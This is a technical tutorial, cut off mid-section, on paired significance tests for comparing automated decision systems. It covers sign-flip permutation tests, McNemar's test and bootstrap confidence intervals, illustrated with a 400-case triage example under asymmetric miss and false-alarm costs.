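# Paired significance tests for comparing automated decision systems on the same items

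## Per-item costs and what a paired comparison measures

A paired significance test compares two systems on the same set of test cases. Each case yields a difference between the two systems' results, and the test measures how often chance alone would produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one. Evaluators apply such tests to search engines, language models, phishing filters and medical triage software. Two general-purpose methods are the sign-flip permutation test, which gives a p-value by reversing the signs of the differences at random, and the bootstrap, which gives a confidence interval by redrawing the test cases with replacement. Both methods start from the per-case differences, so their results depend on how each case is scored.

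### From decisions to costs

An *item* is one test case on which every system makes a decision. A *cost table*, or cost matrix, assigns a number to each combination of correct answer and actual decision. The *cost* of a system on an item is the number in the matching cell. The running example here is a triage task with two possible answers:

| | System flags the case as urgent | System does not flag it |
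|---|---|---|
| Case is urgent | 0 | 10 (a miss) |
| Case is not urgent | 1 (a false alarm) | 0 |

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for using such a table, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If a case is urgent with probability p, leaving it unflagged costs 10p on average and flagging it costs 1 − p, so a system should flag whenever p exceeds 1/11, about 9%. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) set the cost of a missed phishing email at 20 times that of a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev, the only closed-source model in the benchmark, was so underconfident about legitimate mail that this rule flagged 498 of 500 emails.

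A system can use a cost table to make a decision, and an evaluator can use it again to score that decision. Only the scoring matters for a paired comparison, so the systems may reach their decisions by any method.

The costs reflect a judgement about the consequences of each error. For its speaker recognition evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set the cost of missing a target speaker at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, the same values as in the triage table (NIST, 2005). Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, used a finer table to score language models on triage for Nigerian primary care, with three levels of urgency. Treating a patient on site who needed immediate referral cost 20, referring that patient later in the day cost 8, and escalating a patient who could have stayed cost 1 or 3. They also provide one alternative table for settings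 where hospitals have spare capacity and another for settings where they are nearly full, and they call all of these costs illustrative.

If every error has a cost of 1 and every correct decision a cost of 0, accuracy, the share of correct decisions, equals one minus the mean cost. An evaluator who reports accuracy has therefore chosen a cost table, usually without noticing. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of criminal sentencing, where ranking by accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Using equal costs does no harm when the errors are about equally bad, or when one system makes fewer errors of every type. It can mislead when one system makes fewer errors in total but more of the serious ones.

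### Four hundred triage cases

Suppose systems A and B each decide the same 400 items. The *cost difference* on an item is A's cost minus B's cost, so a positive difference means B had the lower cost.

| What happened | Cases | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A misses | 12 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Only B misses | 2 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Only A raises a false alarm | 15 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
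| Only B raises a false alarm | 30 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both miss | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both raise a false alarm | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are correct | 281 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 59 items in the first four rows are *discordant*, meaning that the two systems' costs differ. The other 341 contribute zeros.

System A makes 87 errors (32 misses and 55 false alarms) and B makes 92 (22 misses and 70 false alarms). A is therefore correct on 78.25% of the cases and B on 77%, which puts B 1.25 points behind. The costs point the other way. A's errors cost 375 in total and B's cost 290, or 0.9375 against 0.725 per case. The mean cost difference comes out the same from the discordant items alone:

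$$\bar d = \frac{12(10) - 2(10) + 15(1) - 30(1)}{400} = \frac{85}{400} = 0.2125$$

The size of B's advantage depends on the cost assigned to a miss, set at 10 above. A has 10 more misses than B and 15 fewer false alarms, so if a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, A's mean cost minus B's is (10r − 15)/400. This difference is zero at r = 1.5, and below that A has the lower mean cost. At r = 1 the difference is −0.0125, which is the accuracy gap again. For anyone who thinks a missed emergency is at least twice as bad as a false alarm, B had the lower mean cost on these cases, whatever the exact ratio, though its advantage shrinks to 0.0125 per case at r = 2.

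### The vocabulary of testing

Arithmetic is enough to show that B had a lower average cost on these 400 cases. A test is useful for judging whether B would also have a lower average cost over the wider population of cases that the 400 represent. The figure 0.2125 is an estimate of the average cost difference in that population, which nobody observes directly. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, usually that there is no difference. Here it is the *mean null*, which is that the average cost difference in the population is zero.

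*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a *p-value* as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose a test of the triage data gave p = 0.03. Then, if the mean null and every other assumption of the test were true, 3% of repeated studies would produce a mean difference at least as far from zero as 0.2125. This would not mean that the null has a 3% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes the null. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions and cannot by itself show which of them is false. The null may be wrong, but the items may also have been unsuitable, or the analyst may have picked this comparison out of many because it looked good.

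A *Type I error* is declaring a difference when none exists. An evaluator who uses a valid test and declares a difference whenever p is at most 0.05 makes this error in at most 5% of the studies in which the null is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* that the 5% describes the procedure over many uses, not any single result.

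A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true difference. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and the share that actually do is the procedure's *coverage*. One way to build a 95% interval is to test every possible value of the true difference and keep those with a p-value above 0.05. This interval excludes zero exactly when the test rejects zero. It is more informative than the p-value because it shows how large the difference might be, in the units of the cost table. A p-value does not measure the size of a difference, and with enough cases, a saving too small to matter will produce a tiny p-value.

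*Power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. It increases with that size and with the number of items, and decreases as the cost differences vary more. Low power makes studies look contradictory when they are not. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two independent studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will reach significance only 64% of the time, and only one will 32% of the time.

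These definitions are simple but apparently hard to keep in mind. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians, statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found widespread misreadings in every group. Showing people an estimate with a confidence interval reduced some of the errors, but many remained.

### What pairing buys

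Whether 0.2125 is large depends on how much the mean difference would move from one sample of cases to another. The *standard error* measures that movement. It is the square root of the variance of the individual differences divided by the number of items, and the variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

where A and B stand for the two systems' costs on an item. The covariance is positive when the systems tend to be expensive on the same items. If each system had worked through its own separate sample of cases, the covariance would be zero and the last term would vanish.

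Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to explain why pairing helps. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both students take the same exam, a difference in question difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

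In the triage data, Var(A) is 7.26, Var(B) is 5.15 and the covariance is 4.42. An analyst who ignores the pairing adds the two variances to get 12.41, which over 400 cases gives a standard error of 0.176. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves a variance of 3.57 and a standard error of 0.094. The observed difference of 0.2125 is about 1.2 standard errors from zero on the unpaired calculation and 2.25 on the paired one. As a rough guide, a difference needs to be about two standard errors from zero to reach significance at the 5% level, so this one is significant only on the paired calculation. With separate samples, each system would need nearly 1,400 cases for the same precision.

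Almost all of the covariance comes from the 20 urgent cases that both systems miss, which add 200 to the cost of each system. By chance, another sample might contain 12 such cases, or 30. This variation would add noise to the comparison if each system were tested on a separate sample, but it cancels when both are tested on the same items.

When the two variances are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired standard errors as a "free" reduction in variance for language model evaluations. In Miller's example, two models' scores correlate at 0.5. Miller puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half (1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12), so the example understates the benefit of pairing. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared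 paired and unpaired designs for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired design needed fewer items in every case, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The factor in the triage example, about 3.5, is towards the high end of that range.

Pairing does not reduce the variation that arises when a system answers the same item differently from one run to the next. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05, and a paired one needs 8. Pairing and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging does not help with deterministic triage software, but it can matter more than pairing for a language model that samples its answers.

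The cost table also affects the standard error. The 14 cases that only one system missed supply 97% of the sum of squared cost differences, so the cost comparison depends mostly on how those cases split, 12 to 2. If every error costs 1 instead, those cases count no more than the false alarms, and the gap is 0.0125 in A's favour with a standard error of 0.019, well within one standard error of zero. The evidence that B is cheaper is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that A is more accurate.

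### What the items stand for

All of this assumes that the 400 cases are a sample from a larger population. Miller treats test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Kotawala notes that without an assumption like this, the gap on these items is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test.

In an example from Wang, A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and B answers 52, and both would give identical answers if asked again. B is certainly better by two on those questions. But a fresh draw of 100 questions would typically change either score by about five, so the result is poor evidence that B is better in general. When only the fixed set matters, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions, the only noise comes from running the systems again.

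*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the given items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar items. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only estimates of generalized accuracy have to allow for the choice of items.

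For triage, the natural population is the patients on whom the software will be used. Cases drawn at random from a clinic's records can represent that clinic's patients, but cases written or selected to be difficult represent only difficult cases. A significant result on difficult cases is weak evidence of how the systems would compare in an ordinary week. Gabriel and Olawuyi, for instance, deliberately made half of their 200 cases emergencies to stress the safety measures. That is sensible for finding failures, but it means the mean cost per case does not estimate the mean cost per patient.

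The mix of cases can determine which system costs less. In the triage data, B's advantage on urgent cases is worth 100 and its disadvantage on the rest is worth 15. If both systems' error rates on each type of case stay the same, A costs less once the ratio of urgent to other cases falls below 15% of its value in the test set. NIST addressed this problem in 2005 by fixing the share of target speakers at 1% and weighting the error rates accordingly. Under those weights, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate costs about ten times as much as a one-point rise in the miss rate, although a single miss costs ten times as much as a single false alarm.

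No test can correct for an unsuitable sample. Greenland and colleagues remark that assumptions of random sampling are often easy to state but hard to satisfy or verify, and that so-called non-parametric methods also depend on them. The usual formulas also assume that the items are drawn independently, which is false when many of them come from one template.

### How anyone knows that a test works

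A proof can show that a test keeps its Type I error rate at or below 5% for every population that meets certain conditions, but it does not show whether a particular set of triage cases meets them. In a simulation, the researcher builds the population and knows the true difference, so they can count false rejections and measure coverage and power directly. These results apply to populations like the simulated ones, and results from a simulation with well-behaved differences may not apply to data in which 14 cases account for nearly all the variance.

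Re-analysis of recorded outputs uses real data, with all their skew and ties, but the true difference is unknown. *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Smucker, Allan and Carterette, 2007) compared several tests on 18,820 pairs of search systems and reported which ones agreed. Agreement is useful to know about, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. Published comparisons show how often people test for significance and whether correcting for multiple comparisons changed their conclusions, but they seldom show whether the declared winner was the better system.

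## The sign-flip permutation test and the assumptions that make it valid

In the triage data, the mean cost difference is 2.25 standard errors from zero. Getting a p-value from this usually means assuming that the mean is normally distributed, which is hard to take for granted when 14 of the 400 cases account for nearly all the variation. The sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption. It compares the observed mean with the means that the same differences would produce if their signs were random. However, it requires the differences to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, and unequal error costs can easily break that symmetry.

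### From Darwin's maize to an algorithm

Charles Darwin grew 15 pairs of maize plants, one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised in each pair, to find out whether crossing produced taller plants. Fisher used the heights to illustrate paired testing in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). The 15 height differences add up to 314 eighths of an inch in favour of the crossed plants. Student's t-test, which assumes that the differences come from a normal distribution, gives t = 2.148, barely above the 5% significance threshold of 2.145.

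According to R Documentation's *ZeaMays*, the help page for the data, Fisher applied a different test to the same pairs in Section 21 of the book, treating the sign of each difference as random. If crossing has no effect on growth, a difference of +49 was as likely as one of −49. Fifteen signs can combine in 32,768 ways, and 1,726 of these give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 314, so the p-value is 0.0527. The t-test gives practically the same p-value, 0.0497, although the two fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

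*Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data* argues from Darwin's description that his plants were not true pairs, so the test is sound but does not suit his experiment. Software comparisons avoid this problem because both systems decide the same item.

For n items with cost differences d₁, …, dₙ, the full test has three steps:

1. Add up the differences to get the observed total S.
2. Go through all 2ⁿ ways of keeping or reversing the sign of each difference, and add up the differences each time.
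3. Report as the p-value the share of these totals that are at least as far from zero as S. The observed pattern counts as one of the 2ⁿ.

Using the mean in place of the total would give the same answer, since every total has the same divisor.

When the two systems have equal costs on an item, the difference is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing, so the item has no effect on the p-value. In the triage data, the 341 items with equal costs multiply the number of sign patterns by 2³⁴¹ without changing the share that are extreme. The analyst can drop them and work with the 59 discordant items. Adding 10,000 cases that both systems decide correctly would shrink the mean difference towards zero but would not change the p-value.

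The number of discordant items also limits how small the p-value can be. The result is most extreme when every difference has the same sign, and only that pattern and its mirror image are that far from zero. With m discordant items, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ᵐ, or 2¹⁻ᵐ. Five items give 0.0625 at best and six give 0.031, so a two-sided p-value below 0.05 needs at least six. If B avoids five of A's misses and the systems agree everywhere else, the p-value is 0.0625 whether a miss costs 10 or 10,000. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation*, describes a regression with only three independent signs, where the smallest attainable p-value was 0.25 and no result could have been significant.

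### Drawing sign patterns at random

Fifty-nine signs combine in about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ ways, too many to list. The usual solution is to draw M sign patterns at random and count the number k whose totals are at least as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{M+1}$$

The added ones are easy to forget, and Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain what goes wrong without them in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null is true, the observed total is one more random draw, equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 totals, so k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to M. An analyst who reports k/M and rejects at 5% therefore rejects a true null with probability (⌊0.05M⌋ + 1)/(M + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is 9.5% for 20 random patterns and 5.1% for 1,000.

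For a single test with thousands of patterns, the error is negligible. It becomes serious when many tests are run and corrected for their number, because a p-value computed as k/M can be exactly zero, and the correction leaves it at zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each, and about 30 would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

According to *Exact testing with random permutations (2014)*, the draws must all be distinct and exclude the observed pattern for the formula to be exact. Independent draws can repeat a pattern or reproduce the observed one, and the formula then gives a p-value slightly larger than the exact one, which makes the test conservative. With 59 discordant items, such repeats almost never happen.

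Sampling sign patterns also adds noise to the p-value. If the true p-value is 0.025, estimates based on 999 patterns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.005. With 9,999 patterns, this falls to 0.0016. Both choices of M, the number of patterns drawn, make M + 1 a multiple of 20, so the test's false positive rate can reach the full 5%.

### Exact p-values without listing the patterns

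Cost tables usually contain whole numbers, which makes sampling unnecessary. Many sign patterns give the same total, so a program can track the probability of each total instead of listing every pattern. In the triage data, the total can be any odd number from −185 to 185, so the program tracks 186 values instead of 5.8 × 10¹⁷ patterns. It starts by assigning probability 1 to a total of 0, then takes the items one at a time. For each item, it splits the probability at every total in half, moving one half up by the size of the item's difference and the other half down by the same amount.

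Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell developed this method for language processing in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022), along with a faster version that combines groups of items by Fourier transform. With 10,000 sentences, the faster version took about a tenth of a second, while drawing 20,000 random patterns took roughly ten times as long. (The sampling routine they used for comparison returns k/M, without the added ones.) *A Fast and Exact Randomisation Test for Comparing Two Systems* (2021), a conference paper on information retrieval, had already presented an exact test. The method can also handle costs such as 2.5, because the analyst can double the whole table to make them whole numbers.

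Another option is the saddlepoint approximation, a formula for the tail of the distribution that Daniels proposed for this test in 1955. In *The saddlepoint approximation for averages of conditionally independent random variables*, Niu, Ray Choudhury and Katsevich (2025) gave it its first rigorous justification. They proved that its error becomes small relative to the p-value itself, so it remains useful for p-values far too small to estimate by random sampling. This matters in genetics, where researchers may run millions of tests, but is unnecessary for comparing a few systems.

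### The 400 triage cases

In the triage data, the differences sum to S = 85. Fourteen of them have size 10 and 45 have size 1, so whether a random assignment of signs reaches 85 depends mainly on how many of the fourteen larger differences are positive.

| Split of the 14 larger differences | Their total | Needed from the 45 smaller ones | Chance of getting it | Patterns with this split, out of 16,384 |
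|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 positive, 0 negative | 140 | −55 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 13 positive, 1 negative | 120 | −35 or more | almost 1 | 14 |
| 12 positive, 2 negative | 100 | −15 or more | 0.992 | 91 |
| 11 positive, 3 negative | 80 | 5 or more | 0.276 | 364 |
| 10 positive, 4 negative | 60 | 25 or more | 0.0001 | 1,001 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 205.8 out of 16,384, or 0.01256. Totals of −85 or less are equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0251.

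A normal approximation gives nearly the same result. With random signs, the total has mean zero and variance equal to the sum of the squared differences, here 14 × 100 + 45 = 1,445. The observed total of 85 is therefore 85/√1445 = 2.24 standard deviations from zero, giving p = 0.0253.

The p-value depends on the cost of a miss, as the mean difference did.

| Cost of a miss | Total S | Sum of squares | Exact p | p from the normal approximation |
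|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 59 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 35 | 395 | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 45 | 549 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 55 | 731 | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 85 | 1,445 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 185 | 5,645 | 0.013 | 0.014 |

The p-value from the normal approximation falls below 0.05 at a miss cost of about 6.3. The exact p-value does so just above 6, where it drops abruptly from 0.060 to 0.049. At a cost of exactly 6, many sign patterns tie with the observed total and so count as extreme. At a slightly higher cost, they fall short of the observed total and no longer count. Beyond a cost of about 30, the exact p-value stays at 0.013 because the false alarms can no longer offset a different split of the misses.

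If one evaluator counts a missed emergency as 5 false alarms and another counts it as 10, they would therefore report different verdicts on identical decisions without either being wrong. Evaluators should set these weights before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses them afterward can also choose the verdict.

### Why symmetry makes the test exact

The *symmetry null* is the hypothesis that the differences are independent and that each is as likely to take any value as its negative. If D is the list of differences and sD is the same list after applying the sign pattern s, then under the symmetry null D and sD have the same probability distribution for every s.

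Now take any one list and all of its 2ⁿ flipped versions. Each version has its own p-value, but all of them produce the same collection of 2ⁿ totals, so each p-value depends only on where that version's total ranks in the collection. No more than 5% of the versions can have totals in the most extreme 5%, and ties can only lower that share. In symbols, for any significance level α,

$$P\big(p(D)\le\alpha\big)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{s}P\big(p(sD)\le\alpha\big)=E\left[\frac{\#\{s:\,p(sD)\le\alpha\}}{2^n}\right]\le\alpha$$

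The first step uses symmetry, the second exchanges a sum and an expectation, and the third is the ranking argument. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, give a general version of this proof, which they credit to Hoeffding (1952). They show that it also holds for randomly drawn patterns, provided the observed pattern is included among them.

The proof holds for any number of items and any symmetric distribution. The items can have different distributions, so easy and difficult cases can appear together, and the variance need not be finite.

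The sign-flip test does require independence. Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, studied the simpler sign test, which uses only the signs of the differences. When normally distributed observations are positively correlated, that test rejects a true null too often, and its error rate approaches 100% as the correlation approaches 1. This happens because correlated observations tend to share a sign, and a surplus of one sign counts as evidence of an effect. Triage cases written from one template can cause the same problem, and the usual remedy is to flip the signs of all the differences in a cluster together.

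### The symmetry null and the mean null

An evaluator who wants to know which system costs less on average is asking about the mean null. The symmetry null is stronger because it implies that the mean difference is zero (when a mean exists), while a zero mean difference does not imply symmetry. Fisher drew a similar distinction for the maize. His general hypothesis was that the two kinds of plant have equal average heights in the long run, and the t-test examines a "somewhat more limited hypothesis" that the heights of both kinds come from one normal population.

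For the triage task, the symmetry null requires a difference of +10 to be as likely as one of −10, and +1 to be as likely as −1. This means that the two systems must have the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate. The mean null allows both rates to differ if the costs cancel out. At a miss cost of 10, it holds if B raises ten extra false alarms for every miss it avoids.

When every error counts as 1, the two hypotheses coincide. The differences can then only be +1, 0 or −1, and their mean is zero exactly when +1 and −1 are equally likely. *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples* (Dutz and Zhang, 2025) makes the same observation about differences limited to −L, 0 and L. The sign-flip test is then the exact form of *McNemar's test*, a standard method from 1947 for paired yes-or-no data. It treats the discordant items, those that only one system gets wrong, as coin tosses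 and calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In the triage data, A alone is wrong on 27 cases and B alone on 32, so p = 0.60. This test for a difference in accuracy is exact for independently sampled cases and needs no extra assumption about symmetry.

McNemar's test can also be applied to each type of error separately. B missed 2 of the 14 emergencies that only one system missed (p = 0.013) and raised 30 of the 45 false alarms that only one system raised (p = 0.036). B probably misses fewer emergencies and probably raises more false alarms, as expected if it flags cases more readily. These results are strong evidence against the symmetry null, but they do not establish whether the average costs differ.

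Dutz and Zhang prove that, once the differences can take more than four values, no exact test of the mean null can be built by transforming the data in ways that leave their distribution unchanged under the null. The result applies to the triage differences, which can take five values (−10, −1, 0, 1 and 10). Dutz and Zhang find this somewhat reassuring, because it means that analysts who use the sign-flip test are not overlooking a better test of the same kind.

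Other kinds of test can guarantee the error rate for the mean, but usually with much less power. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires only that each triage difference lie between −10 and 10. For a mean of 0.2125 over 400 cases, it gives an uninformative upper bound on the p-value, greater than 1.

### Two systems that differ only in their threshold

The gap between the two null hypotheses can matter a great deal in small samples. Suppose that a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, which puts Elkan's threshold at 1/21. A case that is urgent with exactly that probability has the same expected cost whether or not a system flags it. Now suppose that systems A and B disagree only about cases like these, and that B flags them while A does not. With probability 1/21 the case is urgent, A pays 20 and the difference is +20. Otherwise B pays 1 for a false alarm and the difference is −1.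 The mean difference is

$$\frac{1}{21}(20)+\frac{20}{21}(-1)=0$$

The mean null is true, and the differences are about as far from symmetric as they could be.

In a sample of 20 such cases, the probability that none is urgent is (20/21)²⁰, or about 38%. When none is urgent, all 20 differences are −1, the sign-flip p-value is 2⁻¹⁹ (roughly two in a million), and the test rejects the null hypothesis, with A as the cheaper system. When at least one case is urgent, the test almost never rejects. Its Type I error rate is therefore about 38% instead of the 5% the evaluator chose.

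The t-test has no advantage here, because when all the differences are −1, their standard deviation and the estimated standard error are both zero. None of the observed differences reflects the rare, serious error, so the evaluator could anticipate it only by knowing from other sources how serious a miss can be.

This situation can arise in practice because developers often compare two versions of a system that differ mainly in how readily they flag a case. If both thresholds are close to the best one for the cost table, the average costs will be nearly equal, but the differences will consist of many small losses and a few large gains. The mean null is then roughly true even though the symmetry null is false.

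### What a large sample repairs

The problem shrinks with more cases. For the +20 and −1 differences, the sign-flip test's error rate falls from about 14% with 100 cases to 6.5% with 400.

Under random sign flips, the total of the differences has mean zero and variance Σdᵢ². Across repeated studies, the total has variance n·Var(d), where Var(d) = E[d²] − (E[d])². If the mean null is true, E[d] is zero, so this variance equals n·E[d²], which Σdᵢ² estimates well in a large sample. Both distributions also approach the normal curve as n increases, so the test's reference distribution approaches the correct one whether or not the differences are symmetric. Ritzwoller and colleagues conclude that the test's error rate converges to its nominal level under the mean null if the differences are independent and identically distributed with finite variance.

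Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2020), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, proved a similar result without requiring identical distributions, and they note that it holds even for very skewed terms. The terms must be independent with mean zero and finite variance, and very large values must contribute a share of the total variance that shrinks to zero as the number of terms grows. Any finite cost table guarantees finite variance, so in practice the condition on large values is the one to worry about.

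Halkiewicz expresses that condition as a ratio that has to approach zero, and also proposes a warning measure that can be computed from the data. Each item's share of the sum of squares is dᵢ²/Σdⱼ². Squaring the shares, adding them up and taking the reciprocal gives an effective sample size:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum d_i^2\right)^2}{\sum d_i^4}=\frac{1445^2}{140{,}045}\approx 14.9$$

The 400 triage cases therefore count as about 15 in the large-sample argument. Halkiewicz offers this measure only as a warning, since it comes from a single noisy sample. It also ignores the direction of the differences. The triage data include large differences of both signs, 12 positive and 2 negative, so they are less lopsided than the threshold example. Estimating the error rate for data like these requires simulation.

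Statisticians often repair permutation tests by dividing the statistic by its standard error. This can be essential when two groups are separate. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that if the groups differ in both size and variance, a permutation test on the plain difference in means can have the wrong error rate however large the sample, and standardising cures it. In the paired case it changes nothing. Write Q for the sum of squared differences. The squared t statistic is

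$$t^2=\frac{(n-1)\,S^2}{nQ-S^2}$$

Flipping signs never changes Q, so t² increases whenever S² does. The two statistics therefore rank the sign patterns identically and give exactly the same p-value. Halkiewicz makes this point about a statistic closely related to t and adds that such scaling cannot correct for asymmetry when a few terms dominate.

### The new result for randomised experiments

In *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (November 2026), Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen studied experiments in which a coin toss decides which member of each pair receives a treatment. The classical justification for a sign-flip test in this setting assumes Fisher's *sharp null*, that the treatment affects nobody. Researchers usually care more about the *weak null*, that the effects average to zero over the people in the study, even if some are helped and others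 harmed. Sudijono and colleagues proved that if outcomes are binary, such as recovered or not recovered, the test controls its Type I error rate under the weak null at every sample size. The same therefore holds for the exact form of McNemar's test, although the theorem may not fully close the gap between the two hypotheses.

Their proof shows that opposing effects make the test more conservative. When a treatment helps some people and harms an equal number, the estimate varies less than the sign-flip distribution implies, so extreme results are rarer and the false-positive rate stays at or below the nominal level.

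The restriction to binary outcomes is necessary. Sudijono and colleagues give a counterexample with six pairs and outcomes of 0, ½ and 1. In four pairs the treatment has no effect, but one member always scores 1 and the other always 0. The observed difference is always +½ in one of the remaining pairs and −½ in the other. With probability 1/16, random assignment favours the treatment in all four of the no-effect pairs. The one-sided p-value is then 3/64, or 0.047, so the test rejects at the 5% level at least 6.25% of the time although the average effect is zero. The theorem also does not cover triage costs of 0, 1 and 10, because they are not binary.

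A second obstacle is that nothing is randomly assigned when two systems run on the same items. In a trial, each patient reveals only one of two possible outcomes, and the uncertainty comes from random assignment. In a system comparison, both outcomes are recorded for every item, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of items. The arithmetic can be identical in both situations, but the justifications must differ. Hemerik and Goeman, in *Another Look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, argue more generally that "permutation test" and "randomisation test" should refer to two distinct classes with major conceptual differences.

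The theorem therefore changes little for comparisons of automated systems. If every error has the same cost, the mean null and the symmetry null already coincide, so the sign-flip test is exact without the theorem. If the costs differ, the theorem does not apply. The triage p-value of 0.025 is exact for testing whether the two systems have the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate, but it relies on the large-sample argument for testing whether they have the same average cost.

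## Bootstrap confidence intervals for the mean cost difference

The sign-flip test gives p = 0.025 for the triage data, which is evidence against a zero difference but does not show how much B might save. A confidence interval does, and the *bootstrap*, introduced by Bradley Efron in 1979, is a general way to build one. It treats the sample as the population and draws new samples from it. The differences need not be symmetric, but the sample must contain enough of the costly errors, because resampling cannot produce errors that are not in the sample.

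### Resampling whole items

For n items and two systems, the paired bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw n items at random, with replacement, from the n items in the test set. Some items come up several times and others not at all.
2. Take both systems' costs on each drawn item and compute the mean cost difference.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and more when accuracy matters.
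4. Use the spread of the resampled means to set the limits of the interval.

Each time an item is drawn, the resample includes every system's result on that item. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) applies each draw of item numbers to several training methods in this way. With two systems, this is the same as resampling the list of differences. Drawing items separately for A and B would lose the benefit of pairing.

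In the triage data, the resampled means centre on 0.2125 with a standard deviation of 0.094, and the middle 95% run from about 0.035 to 0.405. The textbook formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.027 to 0.398. By either method, B saves roughly 0.03 to 0.40 per case.

### Percentile, BCa and studentised intervals

The *percentile interval* is the middle 95% of the resampled means. It is the simplest bootstrap interval, but according to Hesterberg it has two faults. It is too narrow in small samples, partly because the resampled means vary too little, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). That factor is 0.89 for 5 items and almost 1 for 400. The interval also corrects for only about a third of the effect of skewness.

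The triage differences are skewed to the right because A alone missed 12 urgent cases and B alone missed 2. Suppose another sample contained only 6 urgent cases that A alone missed. Its mean difference would be too low, and so would its standard error, since those cases supply most of the variance. An interval around that mean would be too low and too short. To allow for such samples, a good interval has to extend further to the right, towards the long tail. Many people intuitively expect the opposite, that the interval should lean away from large values because they are flukes.

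The *bias-corrected and accelerated* interval, or BCa, still reads its limits from the resampled means but changes which percentiles it uses. Let z₀ be the normal quantile of the share of resampled means below the observed mean. It is zero if exactly half are below, and measures how far the observed mean is from the middle of the resampled ones. The acceleration a measures skewness, which the analyst estimates by leaving out one item at a time and recomputing the mean. For a mean cost difference it works out as

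$$a=\frac{\sum(d_i-\bar d)^3}{6\left[\sum(d_i-\bar d)^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

In place of the 2.5th percentile, BCa uses the percentile

$$\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The upper limit has +1.96 in both places. For the triage data, a is 0.028 and the two percentiles become roughly the 3.5th and the 98.3rd, giving an interval of about 0.05 to 0.42. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports better coverage for BCa than for the percentile interval when the quantity of interest is a mean.

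The *studentised* interval, or bootstrap-t, deals directly with the link between the mean and its standard error. For each resample, the analyst computes

$$t^*=\frac{\bar d^*-\bar d}{SE^*}$$

where the starred quantities come from the resample. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of t* replace the ±1.96 of the textbook formula, and they change places:

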